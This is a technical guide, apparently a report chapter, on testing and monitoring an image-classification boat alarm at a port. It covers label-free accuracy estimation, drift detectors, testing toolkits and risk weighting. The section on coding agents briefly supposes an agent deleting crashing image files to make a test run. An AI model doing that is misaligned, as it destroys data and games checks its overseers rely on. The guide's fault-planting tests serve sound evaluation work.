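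The relation can be negative on 77% of the images and still strongly positive on the total, because correlation doesn't measure the size of a change. For example, if a better model loses 2 points on the 77% and gains 20 on the rest, its overall accuracy rises by about 3 points. The fall in accuracy on the 55,000 images could therefore be small.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for a negative correlation, so finding one is less surprising than it would be in a random sample. But they measured it on models not used in the search, and the result held when the search models and the test models were different types of network. Choosing the hardest images gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlation. The reversed set ranged from 6% of the images in a dataset of sketches to about half of the comments in a test of toxicity detection. An estimate from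 the line may therefore be accurate on average but badly wrong for a particular group of patients.

Researchers also dispute whether the benchmarks that show the line are well chosen. These benchmarks are often used to test whether models rely on spurious correlations, which are clues that work in the training data but not elsewhere, like the scanner marks in the three-hospital example. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of these benchmarks don't change the spurious clues enough to do harm. If they did, models that relied on the clues would do better on familiar data and worse on shifted data, and the strong positive line would disappear. A later version of the paper recommends looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change these clues.

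The argument is convincing for benchmarks meant to detect spurious clues. Those benchmarks can still be useful for estimating accuracy, since many real changes may leave the clues intact. If researchers kept only datasets without the line, they would lose evidence of how often it holds in ordinary use.

### Correcting a large unlabelled set with a small labelled one

If the port can label a few hundred field images, it can avoid guessing how the data changed. Prediction-powered inference combines these labels with predictions for all the other images. Let $Z$ be 1 when the model is right about an image and 0 when it is wrong, and let $g$ be any prediction of $Z$ that needs no label. With $L$ labelled and $U$ unlabelled images, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator as

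$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U}g_j+\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big(Z_j-\lambda g_j\big).$$

The first part is the average prediction on the unlabelled images, and the second corrects that average using the labelled ones. $\lambda$ controls how much weight the predictions get. As *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) explains, $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method and $\lambda = 0$ uses only the labels.

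Suppose the port labels 400 images chosen at random, and $g$ is 1 when the confidence is above the ATC threshold. The counts are invented:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold ($g$ = 1) | 300 | 40 |
| Below the threshold ($g$ = 0) | 16 | 44 |

The model is right on 79% of these images, but the threshold predicts 85%, which is 6 points too high. On the 50,000 unlabelled images, the threshold predicts 87%. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected estimate is 87 − 6 = 81%.

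The best value of $\lambda$ here is about 0.62, the covariance of $g$ and $Z$ divided by the variance of $g$. The estimate is then 0.62 × 87% + (79% − 0.62 × 85%), or about 80%, with a 95% margin of error of 3.4 points. The 400 labels alone would give 79% with a margin of 4.0 points, so using the predictions narrows the margin about as much as 160 extra labels would. Treating the 50,000 predictions as if they were labels would give 87% with a margin of only 0.3 points, but that estimate is probably wrong.

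For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimator is correct on average even if $g$ is badly biased, provided the labelled images are a random sample of the same field data. If staff label only images that are easy to judge, the correction will be too small. The number of labels saved depends on how well $g$ predicts errors, and a useless $g$ saves none.

### How accurate the estimates are

Garg and colleagues compared most of the label-free methods on the same models. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling:

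| Data | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, simulated corruptions | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| FMoW satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 11.1 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 27.0 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

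ATC was the best method in every row, but its 14.5-point error on new subtypes is far too large for checking whether a model meets a pass mark. Importance weighting compared images using only the model's confidence, so a version that used known conditions such as visibility might do better.

ATC also did well in a newer comparison by a different group. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested 197 changes in three image-classification tasks. Seven were skin-lesion collections from other institutions, and the rest were simulated corruptions of CIFAR images. The average errors, in points, were:

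| Method | Standard version | Separate setting for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 4.45 | 2.93 |

Separate settings help because a model trained mostly on common classes tends to be overconfident about those and underconfident about rare ones, which a single setting can't correct. Li and colleagues also combined several methods into a tool called MOVAL, which had an error of 3.09 points. They report a 36% improvement over the "best-performing" existing method, which had an error of 4.86. However, they also give a lower error of 4.38 for ATC, perhaps because the two averages cover different confidence scores. Against 4.38, the improvement would be about 29%.

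MOVAL's estimates were much worse for sensitivity and precision than for accuracy. Its average error was 15.8 points for sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model finds, and 24.1 points for precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct. The port cares most about the share of boats detected, so an accuracy estimate within 3 points of the true value could make it overconfident.

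Newer methods use information from outside the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combine the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and measure how closely the original predictions match the combined ones. They report consistent improvements, but a general-purpose model may fail on the same unusual images as the original.

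For language models, *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) estimates accuracy from how uncertain a model is as it writes each part of its answer. In the better of two set-ups, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 13 points for eight of the nine models tested. The best versions of ATC had lower error overall.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Labels | For a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
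| Importance weighting | answers only | reference images | manageable with a few recorded conditions, hard with raw images |
| Average confidence | confidence for each answer | none, or reference images for temperature scaling | easy, but often too optimistic |
| ATC | confidence for each answer | reference images | a good first label-free estimate |
| Disagreement | a second trained copy | none | only if retraining is easy |
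| Agreement line | several models for the same task | reference images | too much work for one model |
| Prediction-powered inference | answers, and preferably confidence | a random field sample | suitable once the labels exist |

A beginner should first label a few hundred random field images and calculate the accuracy with a binomial confidence interval. This takes a few hours and needs no assumption about what changed. ATC can then help decide which cameras or weeks to label next. If its estimate lies well outside the interval, the tester should recalibrate ATC before using it for later weeks. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues similarly recommend checking MOVAL, which is available as a Python package, on a small labelled sample if the change is severe.

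### Drift monitoring after release

A drift monitor compares each new batch of inputs or outputs with a reference batch and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. One common measure, the population stability index, divides a column of data into bins:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (p_i-r_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of new records in bin $i$ and $r_i$ is the reference share. Users often set the alarm at 0.2.

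An alarm on inputs shows that they have probably changed, but not whether the model has become less accurate. If the port repaints its quay, every image changes, but the model may still find every boat. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that statistical tests on inputs take no account of the model's performance. Conversely, if the port starts counting paddleboards as boats, accuracy may fall although the images look the same as before.

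*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a Canadian hospital system. A monitor that combined image features with a classifier's outputs detected the first wave after some delay, but the classifier's average ROC-AUC for 14 conditions barely changed. The stable average doesn't prove that the classifier was still safe to use, because an average can hide a drop for one condition, and a new disease may need a label that the classifier doesn't have.

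The result also casts some doubt on the suggestion that a pandemic is a good test of whether models rely on spurious clues, since this pandemic changed the images but had little effect on average performance.

A monitor can also miss real changes when batches are small. Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients. With 4,000 images the monitor detected a 40% increase, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A small clinic might need months to collect enough images.

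Small batches can cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days without drift on a table of census data with 14 columns. The population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. Much of this follows from the PSI formula, because with ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18 (9/50) for 50 records and 0.045 (9/200) for 200.

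Singh recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves. It gave false alarms on fewer than one day in 30. This rate seems too low to expect in practice, because even a single test at the usual 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. Testing 14 independent columns at that level would give at least one false alarm on about half of all days. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of columns, would reduce this to about 5% of days, but the tests would then miss more small changes. A low false-alarm rate also isn't enough to make a detector useful, since another detector in Singh's tests rarely gave false alarms but almost never detected real drift.

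*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor for changes in how well a model's confidence is calibrated, which may raise an alarm even when calibration improves. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tries to flag only harmful changes by measuring disagreement between models, but this approach needs assumptions about how the data can change.

The port should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to measure accuracy again. A joint statement from five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, likewise suggests that hospitals re-evaluate a model when its input data change. After an alarm, the port can label a random sample of the new images and apply prediction-powered inference. It should label a smaller sample every month even without an alarm, because a change that lowers accuracy may leave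 the inputs looking normal.

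## Choosing tools for the tester's skill and access

Labelling a few hundred field images takes no special software, but most other tests need some. Suppose three people could test the port's boat alarm: the berth manager, who knows boats but writes no code; a data analyst, who can adapt existing programs; and an outside specialist, who can write new ones. Their options also depend on the access the supplier gives them. If the supplier offers only a web service that answers "boat" or "no boat", even the specialist can't calculate the model's gradients, and nobody can use methods that need its confidence, such as ATC. The port should negotiate access before it signs the contract. A supplier that won't hand over its model may still agree to return confidence scores or let an independent laboratory run white-box tests.

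### Preset tests for people who don't code

Several tools let testers run preset tests from a web page. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation* describes one such tool, Checkmaite, for people who know their own models and images but may not be data scientists. It measures a model's performance, tests the model's robustness with NRTK's simulated conditions, and helps explain the model's answers. Checkmaite handles image classification and object detection, so it suits the boat alarm but not the port's message reader.

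HEART is a Python library that gives test engineers a selection from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a large collection of attacks and defences that IBM started and a Linux Foundation body now maintains. HEART also has a low-code application for testing models against deliberate attacks.

"Low-code" describes only the testing in checkmaite. According to OpenTeams, somebody has to start the tool with a typed command before it opens in a browser, so the berth manager will probably need a colleague to set it up.

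Preset tests let her find conditions that worsen the alarm's performance and compare two models on the same images. If simulated haze cuts the share of boats detected from 92% to 60% (invented figures), she has good reason to question the supplier. A good result is weaker evidence, because nobody has matched the haze setting to visibility at the berth and a preset attack may be weak.

She is also likely to make mistakes that the form won't catch. She may compare a model that reports every boat above 50% confidence with one that reports only those above 90%, and the second will seem to miss more boats. She may also try several settings and remember the one that scored best. But she is better placed than the specialist to notice that the simulated fog looks nothing like fog at the berth, or that the label file omits the kayaks.

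The US defence programme behind several of these tools had such users in mind early on. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a 2024 slide deck from what was then the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), gives the aim of helping testers without AI expertise "reach an ~80-90% solution". The slides don't define the missing 10–20% or report how many testers reached that level. Researchers could test this by giving non-specialists and specialists the same faulty models, then counting the faults each group found and the false conclusions it drew. The introductions to HEART and checkmaite describe their intended users but report no such study, so they are weak evidence that a web form lets non-specialists test models well.

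### Notebooks and configuration files

An analyst can start from a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with runnable code. IBM publishes a catalogue of notebooks for the HEART library, which has three modules. Estimators wrap a model so the other modules can use it, attacks alter the images, and metrics score the results. The analyst can replace the example model and images with the port's own without changing the rest of the notebook.

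Leaving tutorial code unchanged can be a mistake. HEART's *DoD Tutorial* follows a fictional engineer who checks a drone's object detector before attacking it. Her code runs the detector on five images and stores every detection with more than 90% confidence as a correct answer. It then runs the detector on the same images again and scores the new detections against the stored ones. The mean average precision is 1, the highest possible value, and the tutorial concludes that the detector is working properly.

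Almost any detector would get this score, because the code compares the detector with itself. Its less confident detections don't lower the score either, since average precision ranks detections by confidence and all the stored answers come first. An analyst who copied the code could report perfect accuracy for a model that misses half the boats. The comparison is useful after an attack, when it shows how far the detections have changed, but the score on unaltered images has to come from human labels. One way to check that the code uses those labels is to shuffle them between images and run it again, which should make the score drop sharply.

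Settings copied from the tutorial can also cause errors that the analyst might blame on the model. The tutorial resizes every image to 800 by 800 pixels, which makes every boat 44% narrower relative to its height if the port's frames are 3,840 by 2,160.

NIST's *Dioptra* is a platform for teams that run many experiments. A user combines components in a text file, starts the experiment from a web page or a Python program, and can look up its full history later. Dioptra also saves snapshots of the components so that others can repeat the work. NIST intends it for developers testing their own models, buyers assessing a supplier's models, and auditors checking compliance. The web page makes it easier to run tests that are already packaged, but users still have to write code for a new kind of test.

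NIST's *Motivation* explains that the number of possible combinations makes this kind of organisation necessary. Six attacks, four defences, three models and two datasets make 144 experiments. At 20 minutes each, they would take two days of computing, and testers would need a log to know which ones used the old labels.

Dioptra runs in Docker containers, which package a program with the software it needs. Release 1.1.0, current in May 2026, has user accounts, but its description still lists access controls as "coming soon". A buyer with confidential models from two rival suppliers should probably run a separate copy of Dioptra for each supplier.

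An analyst with good labels and matched severities can estimate accuracy in each condition of the operating profile, with a confidence interval, and compare it with the pass mark. If the supplier provides the model's internals, the analyst can also run AutoAttack for an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If the attack finds surprisingly few errors, a specialist should review the result, because this can be a sign of a weak attack.

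### How MAITE connects different tools

The analyst may want to combine NRTK's haze, the supplier's model and a metric from HEART. MAITE, short for Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering, makes this easier by fixing how the parts exchange data:

1. The dataset returns an image, its correct answer and any extra information, such as the camera's name.
2. An augmentation, which is MAITE's term for a function that alters test data, takes a batch of these items and returns an altered batch.
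3. The model takes the altered images and returns its predictions.
4. The metric compares the predictions with the correct answers.

A tester can replace any of these parts without rewriting the others. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* describes adapters that turn NRTK perturbations into MAITE augmentations for classification and detection.

A common interface reduces the code needed to connect models to testing tools, and the reduction grows with the number of tools. Connecting three models directly to four tools could take 12 pieces of code. With a common interface, it takes at most seven, one for each model and each tool, and a fourth model would add one piece instead of four.

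The same numbers can have different meanings in two datasets that follow the same interface. Suppose a boat's box starts 100 pixels from the left of the image and 200 from the top, and is 30 pixels wide and 20 high. One dataset may store the box's opposite corners (100, 200, 130, 220), while another may store its position and size (100, 200, 30, 20). An automatic format check may accept either, since both are lists of four numbers. But a metric designed for corners will count correct detections as errors if it is given position and size.

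The scale of pixel values causes similar trouble. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 is mild if pixel values run from 0 to 255, but it destroys the image if they run from 0 to 1. The analyst should first run unaltered images through the whole test pipeline and check that the score is close to the one from the model's usual software, then add the corruption and look at some of the images that reach the model.

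### Writing new corruptions and attacks

The specialist can test conditions that no existing tool covers. For example, NRTK has no function for dirt on the lens, so the specialist could photograph a salt-stained lens and write a corruption that imitates it. The specialist can also choose an attack from ART's full collection and adapt it to a particular defence. EasyRobust, an open-source library from Alibaba for training and testing image classifiers, is also suited to people who write code.

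A new corruption function has no other users to find its bugs, so it needs its own tests. It should return the original image at severity zero, do more damage as severity increases, and give the same output each time for the same seed. If the function moves objects, it should move their labels too. The specialist can first try a new attack on a model with a known weakness, because if the attack can't fool an undefended model, its failure against a defended one isn't evidence that the defended model is safe.

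Specialists can draw the strongest conclusions. They can report how the model performed against an attacker who knows the defence and has a stated level of access and budget, although the measured accuracy is still only an upper bound on the model's accuracy against such an attacker.

Specialists make mistakes too. Someone who built a defence tends to try the attacks it was designed to stop, so another specialist should test it. A specialist may also spend three weeks on an elaborate printed pattern without noticing that the alarm misses ordinary boats in drizzle, a problem the berth manager could have found in an afternoon.

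### The state of JATIC

HEART, NRTK and checkmaite are all linked to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a US defence programme that develops software for testing AI models. CDAO's slides list three problems JATIC was meant to solve: testers who lacked knowledge of AI, tools that didn't transfer easily between military settings, and too few tools for realistic conditions. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes a one-year, $2.2 million award to develop and maintain NRTK and a toolkit for explaining models' answers.

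The programme appears secure for now. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* listed JATIC among the office's tools in July 2026, and OpenTeams gives JATIC's funding period as fiscal years 2023 to 2029, which would end in September 2029. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office took its new name on 13 November 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's existing programmes will continue. The office has moved to a new web address, so the port should save copies of any JATIC documents that its test reports rely on.

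### How long testing tools stay active

A tester may need to repeat a test for years, but most open-source robustness tools don't receive updates for that long. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues examined 28 such tools on GitHub in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026). They called a tool active if someone had changed its main code in the previous 180 days. On 21 January 2026, five were active, 22 were inactive and one was archived, meaning its owner had made it read-only. The active tools were ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart.

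Popularity was a poor guide to whether a tool was still active. CleverHans had the most stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) of any tool in the sample, more than 6,400, but was inactive. ASTRA-RL was active and had only 25 stars, though it had started only in 2025.

The median time from a tool's first change to inactivity was 40.6 months. The paper also gives a median of 34.7 months in one place. The two figures differ by almost exactly 180 days, probably because the shorter one runs to the last change and the longer one to the end of the 180-day wait. An estimated 92% of the tools were still active after one year and 30% after five, so a tool active after one year had about a one-in-three chance of still being active four years later. That chance is very approximate because it is based on only 27 tools.

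A tool that is no longer updated may still be usable. Nobody had changed AutoAttack's code since 2023, but RobustBench still uses it to rank models, and an attack used as a fixed standard for comparison is arguably better left unchanged. However, a new version of PyTorch, the library that many of these tools depend on, may stop an old tool from running or alter its results. An old tool also won't include newer attacks.

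The study mostly covers tools for deliberate attacks and doesn't include HEART, NRTK, Dioptra or EasyRobust. Owotogbe and colleagues limited their search to Python projects and favoured popular ones, so the proportions may differ among other projects. Before adopting any tool, the analyst should install it on the port's own computer and reproduce one published result. If that works, the date of the tool's last update matters much less.

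### What to record with each result

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of a testing tool, its dependencies, its settings and its maintenance status. Testers also need to record the model, data and machine, because a change in any of these can alter a score:

| Record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Tool's web address, version and commit (the identifier of one exact state of its code) | an update changes what "severity 3" does |
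| Versions of all other software, or a saved container | a new image library resizes pictures differently |
| Fingerprint of the model file, and its numerical precision | the supplier has replaced the model |
| Fingerprints of the images and labels | somebody has corrected the labels since |
| Severities, order of effects, thresholds and attack steps | another tester runs an easier test |
| Every random seed | the noise differs from run to run |
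| Hardware and date of the test | a different chip changes some answers |
| Tool's maintenance status, with the date and rule used | readers assume that somebody still fixes its bugs |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If any part of the file changes, the hash almost certainly changes too. The tester can't calculate a hash for a model behind a web service, but the port can send the same 100 images before each test and compare the answers with the earlier ones. If more answers differ than between two runs on the same day, the supplier has probably changed the model or the software around it.

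A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but a new version of a tool may use those numbers in a different order and produce different noise. Saving the altered images avoids this problem. Storing 75 corrupted versions of 1,000 images, at 2 megabytes each, takes 150 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk. Running only one seed also doesn't show how much the score depends on the seed, so the tester should run several and report the spread of scores.

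Good records also let the port tell whether a score changed because the model improved or because the test changed. Suppose last year's alarm scored 81% in simulated fog and a new alarm scores 84%, but the port has since updated NRTK. It should run the old alarm again with the updated toolkit. If the old alarm now scores 83%, the new one is only 1 point better, and the other 2 points come from the update.

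### Tests that AI agents write or run

A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, could let the berth manager do some of what the analyst can. She could ask in plain English for a fog test and get a chart within minutes. But she couldn't easily tell whether the code was right, and an error like the one in HEART's tutorial produces a score that nobody wants to question.

Agents may miss such errors too. In Kraishan's experiments, agents often overlooked plausible but wrong values from faulty tools, though they were doing tasks such as travel booking, not robustness testing. Auto-ART's automated check for masked gradients is more relevant but covers only one kind of fault. The evidence is thin because neither result shows how often an agent would write a sound test for the port.

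The port can measure this by planting faults. The specialist prepares ten faulty set-ups, such as a model that never reports a boat, labels shifted by one image, or test images that also appear in the training data. The agent tests each one without knowing about the faults. If it catches all ten, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate for such faults is only about 74%. The specialist should also include some sound set-ups, because an agent that reports a fault every time would catch all ten.

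The agent shouldn't be able to change the test images, labels or pass marks. If a program crashes on some files, an agent told to get it running may delete them, and they could be the only foggy images in the set. The agent should report how many images were scored in each condition, which the berth manager can check without reading code.

### Matching the tests to the tester

The times below are rough estimates for one model and exclude collecting and labelling data.

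| Tester and access | Feasible tests | Cost | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code, answers only | preset corruptions, accuracy on labelled field images | hours to days, plus set-up | before using the results to approve a release |
| Analyst, answers and confidence | matched severities, ATC, standard black-box attacks | days, plus any query fees | of the code and test plan |
| Analyst, full access | the above, plus AutoAttack and tests at reduced precision | days to two weeks, plus computing | when an attack finds few errors |
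| Specialist, answers only | new corruptions, attacks by query or through a similar model, printed patches | weeks, perhaps many queries | by a second specialist if safety depends on it |
| Specialist, full access | the above, plus adaptive attacks and certificates | weeks to months | by someone who didn't build the defence |

If the port has only three days of the specialist's time, it should use the first for a review of the test plan, before any testing starts. A flaw in the plan is easy to fix then, but finding it later could mean repeating weeks of work. The specialist can spend the other two days checking the analyst's code with planted faults and trying to break whichever result looks too good.

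## Combining results into a deployment estimate

After testing, the port has an error rate for each condition and has to decide whether to use the alarm. Averaging all the test results could mislead it, because testers choose how many inputs to run in each condition, and those numbers may not match how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure an accuracy of 94%, and one with 900 dogs and 100 cats would measure 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on German pets would be 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this by weighting the cat and dog results in that ratio.

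### Risk as an expected loss

Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, set out a general form of this weighting. They worked at Volkswagen and at neurocat, a Berlin company, and their main example was choosing a vision system for a self-driving car. They borrowed the definition of risk from statistical decision theory, where it means the average loss that a decision rule causes:

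$$\rho=\int_X\int_N L\big(f(x+\delta)\big)\,dP_x(\delta)\,dP(x)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $\delta$ is a perturbation such as rain, and $L$ is the loss that follows from the model's output $f(x+\delta)$. The inner integral averages over the perturbations that may affect an input, and the outer one averages over the inputs. If $L$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate.

Nobody can calculate these integrals for real photographs, so the tester draws $m$ inputs and $n$ perturbations, tries every pairing and takes the mean loss:

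$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}L\big(f(x_a+\delta_b)\big)$$

Running the model is the expensive part, so Schwerdtner and colleagues store every loss in a risk tensor, a table with more than two dimensions. The entry $R_{i,j,k,\ell}$ holds the loss under loss function $i$ for input $j$ with sample $\ell$ of perturbation type $k$. Attacks get a separate tensor with one dimension fewer, because an attacker makes each change for one particular image. The tester then averages the entries for each scenario to get its risk $\hat\rho_i$, and combines the scenarios:

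$$\hat\rho=\sum_i\alpha_i\hat\rho_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

If the port later learns that fog is more common than it thought, it only has to change the weights $\alpha_i$ and recompute the sum.

The case study compared 20 classifiers for the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. All were residual networks with 72 or 114 layers, but their training differed. The researchers applied sensor faults, random noise, simulated rain and fog, and three standard attacks, and counted how often the predicted class changed. One special loss function used in training made the networks much harder to attack but hardly affected their robustness to the other perturbations, which a single score would have hidden. (Masked gradients could produce the same pattern, so that result needs an adaptive attack to confirm it.)

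Schwerdtner and colleagues based their final ranking on a plain mean of all the indicators. Their demonstration therefore left out the scenario weights, and it counted every changed answer as equally bad. They acknowledged that realistic losses and distributions still had to be worked out for each application.

Later work has used the same kind of sum. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues draw on software reliability engineering. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and weight each cell's error rate by the probability that an input in use will fall in that cell. In *CUBICS* (2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp weight an object detector's results by weather and time of day.

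### Four kinds of weather

The figures in this example are invented. The port tests its alarm on short clips, each recorded when something moves near the berth. It sorts the clips into four conditions that don't overlap, so a clip from a foggy night counts only as fog, and scores the alarm on 400 independent clips from each condition.

| Condition | Share of clips | Error rate | Share × error rate |
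|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 4% | 2.80% |
| Rain | 15% | 9% | 1.35% |
| Night | 10% | 15% | 1.50% |
| Fog | 5% | 30% | 1.50% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.15% |

The port should expect about 715 errors in 10,000 clips, or roughly 7.2%. If it had pooled its 1,600 test clips without weighting them, it would have reported an error rate of 14.5%, about twice as high, because a quarter of the test clips show fog.

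With shares $w_i$, error rates $p_i$ and $n_i$ clips per condition, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}}\approx 1.5\text{ points},$$

which gives an interval from 5.7% to 8.6%. Testing in proportion to use would narrow the margin to 1.2 points with the same 1,600 clips. But only 80 of them would show fog, and the margin on the fog result alone would grow from 4.5 to 10 points. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) shows that equal numbers of tests per condition can also work better when all the failures occur in one rare condition.

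Counting the faults that testers find cannot replace this calculation, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Testers can still concentrate on hard cases, as the port did with fog, provided the weights correct for it afterwards.

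### What the interval leaves out

The 1.5-point margin covers only sampling error. If fog really makes up 10% of clips and clear weather 65%, the estimate rises to 8.45%. The margin hardly changes (1.4 points), so its size would not show the port that the original estimate was wrong. Testing 4,000 clips per condition would narrow the original interval to 6.7–7.6%, leaving the correct figure well outside it.

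The weights matter more when a model's accuracy varies more between tests. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly in one reading test and 55% in another. If the share of questions like those in the harder test rises from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's expected accuracy falls from 87% to 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change lowers its expected accuracy by only about 5 points.

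If the port estimated its shares by counting, it can include their uncertainty. Dong and colleagues give the variance of the total as

$$\sum_i\Big(p_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_i)+w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)\Big).$$

When the shares are estimated from 200 randomly chosen clips, the margin grows from 1.5 to 1.9 points. The formula treats the shares as independent, but a larger share for fog means a smaller one for something else. Accounting for this gives a margin of 1.7 points. When the usage log is short, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) carries the uncertainty about the shares through to the result instead of committing to one set of shares.

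The estimate will mislead if the log comes from an unusually clear year, so the port should also recalculate the total with the shares from its foggiest recent year. After release, it can track how far the shares have moved by halving the sum of their absolute changes, as *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes. In that paper's example, a shift of 0.20 on this measure lowers average success from 96.2% to 94.3%, although performance within each condition stays the same.

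An unrealistic simulation can distort the estimate more than wrong shares can. If real rain, darkness and fog cause 50% more errors than the simulated versions, the true total is 9.3%. The port can detect this only with field data, so it needs to correct its estimate using labelled field clips.

Some conditions may be missing from the profile. The Good–Turing method estimates how often they will occur from the number of conditions that appear exactly once in a log. If 30 detailed combinations, such as sleet at dusk, each appear once in 2,000 clips, then about 30/2,000, or 1.5%, of future clips will show a combination that isn't in the log. If the alarm got all of those clips wrong, the total would rise to about 8.5%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to estimate how much of a model's use falls in conditions with too little data.

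### When errors have different costs

A false alarm costs the port a few minutes of a lookout's time, while a missed boat may cause a collision. Suppose that half the clips contain a boat and that the port counts a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The error rates stay the same as before but now split as follows:

| Condition | Clips with a missed boat | Clips with a false alarm | Share of all errors | Share of total loss |
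|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 3% | 39% | 25% |
| Rain | 3% | 6% | 19% | 15% |
| Night | 9% | 6% | 21% | 26% |
| Fog | 24% | 6% | 21% | 34% |

If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the total loss is 36.4 units per 100 clips. Fog causes the most harm, although more errors occur in clear weather. It would therefore probably be a mistake for a supplier to start with clear weather in order to reduce the error rate.

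The port could make the alarm more sensitive in fog, so that it misses boats in 14% of foggy clips and raises false alarms in 26%. This would raise the error rate in fog from 30% to 40% and the overall error rate from 7.15% to 7.65%, but it would reduce the loss to 32.4 units. If the port considered only the number of errors, it would reject this change even though it is an improvement.

The ratio of ten to one is a judgement, so the port should try others. At 50 to one, fog's share of the loss rises only from 34% to 36%, so the exact ratio makes little difference to where the port should focus its effort. It could matter much more when choosing between two models, if one misses more boats and the other raises more false alarms.

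An error also doesn't always lead to harm. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed evaluation procedure that nobody has yet validated, separates the steps:

$$E[\text{loss}]=P(F)\,P(H\mid F)\,E[S\mid H,F]$$

$F$ is a failure of the system, $H$ is harm that follows despite the safeguards, and $S$ is the severity of that harm. In the port's earlier example, lookouts spotted 95% of the boats that the model missed in clear weather but only half of those it missed in fog. Boats unseen by both the model and the lookouts would then appear in 0.05% of clear clips and 12% of foggy ones. Although clear clips are 14 times as common, fog would produce about 17 times as many unseen boats. Srivastava objects to putting a price on harms such as injury so they can be added to financial losses. The port can avoid this by reporting unseen boats separately from staff time.

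### Attacks need their own line

Schwerdtner and colleagues illustrate their formula with an example that includes a 0.1% chance that someone has altered a road sign to fool the car. The port could include attacks in the same way. If attacks succeed 80% of the time and 0.1% of clips are under attack, the total is 0.999 × 7.15% + 0.001 × 80%, or about 7.2%. If 5% are under attack, it is 10.8%. The port has no good way to choose between these shares, because it can't predict from past logs when somebody will publish a working pattern for a printed patch.

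The average miss rate would mislead the port even if the port knew what share of clips were attacked. Unlike fog, a smuggler can choose the moment that does the most harm, and he may need to hide only one boat on one night. If the cameras record a million clips a year, one attacked clip leaves the average at 7.15%, yet the smuggler has an 80% chance of success. He can also wait for fog, when the alarm misses nearly half the boats even without an attack.

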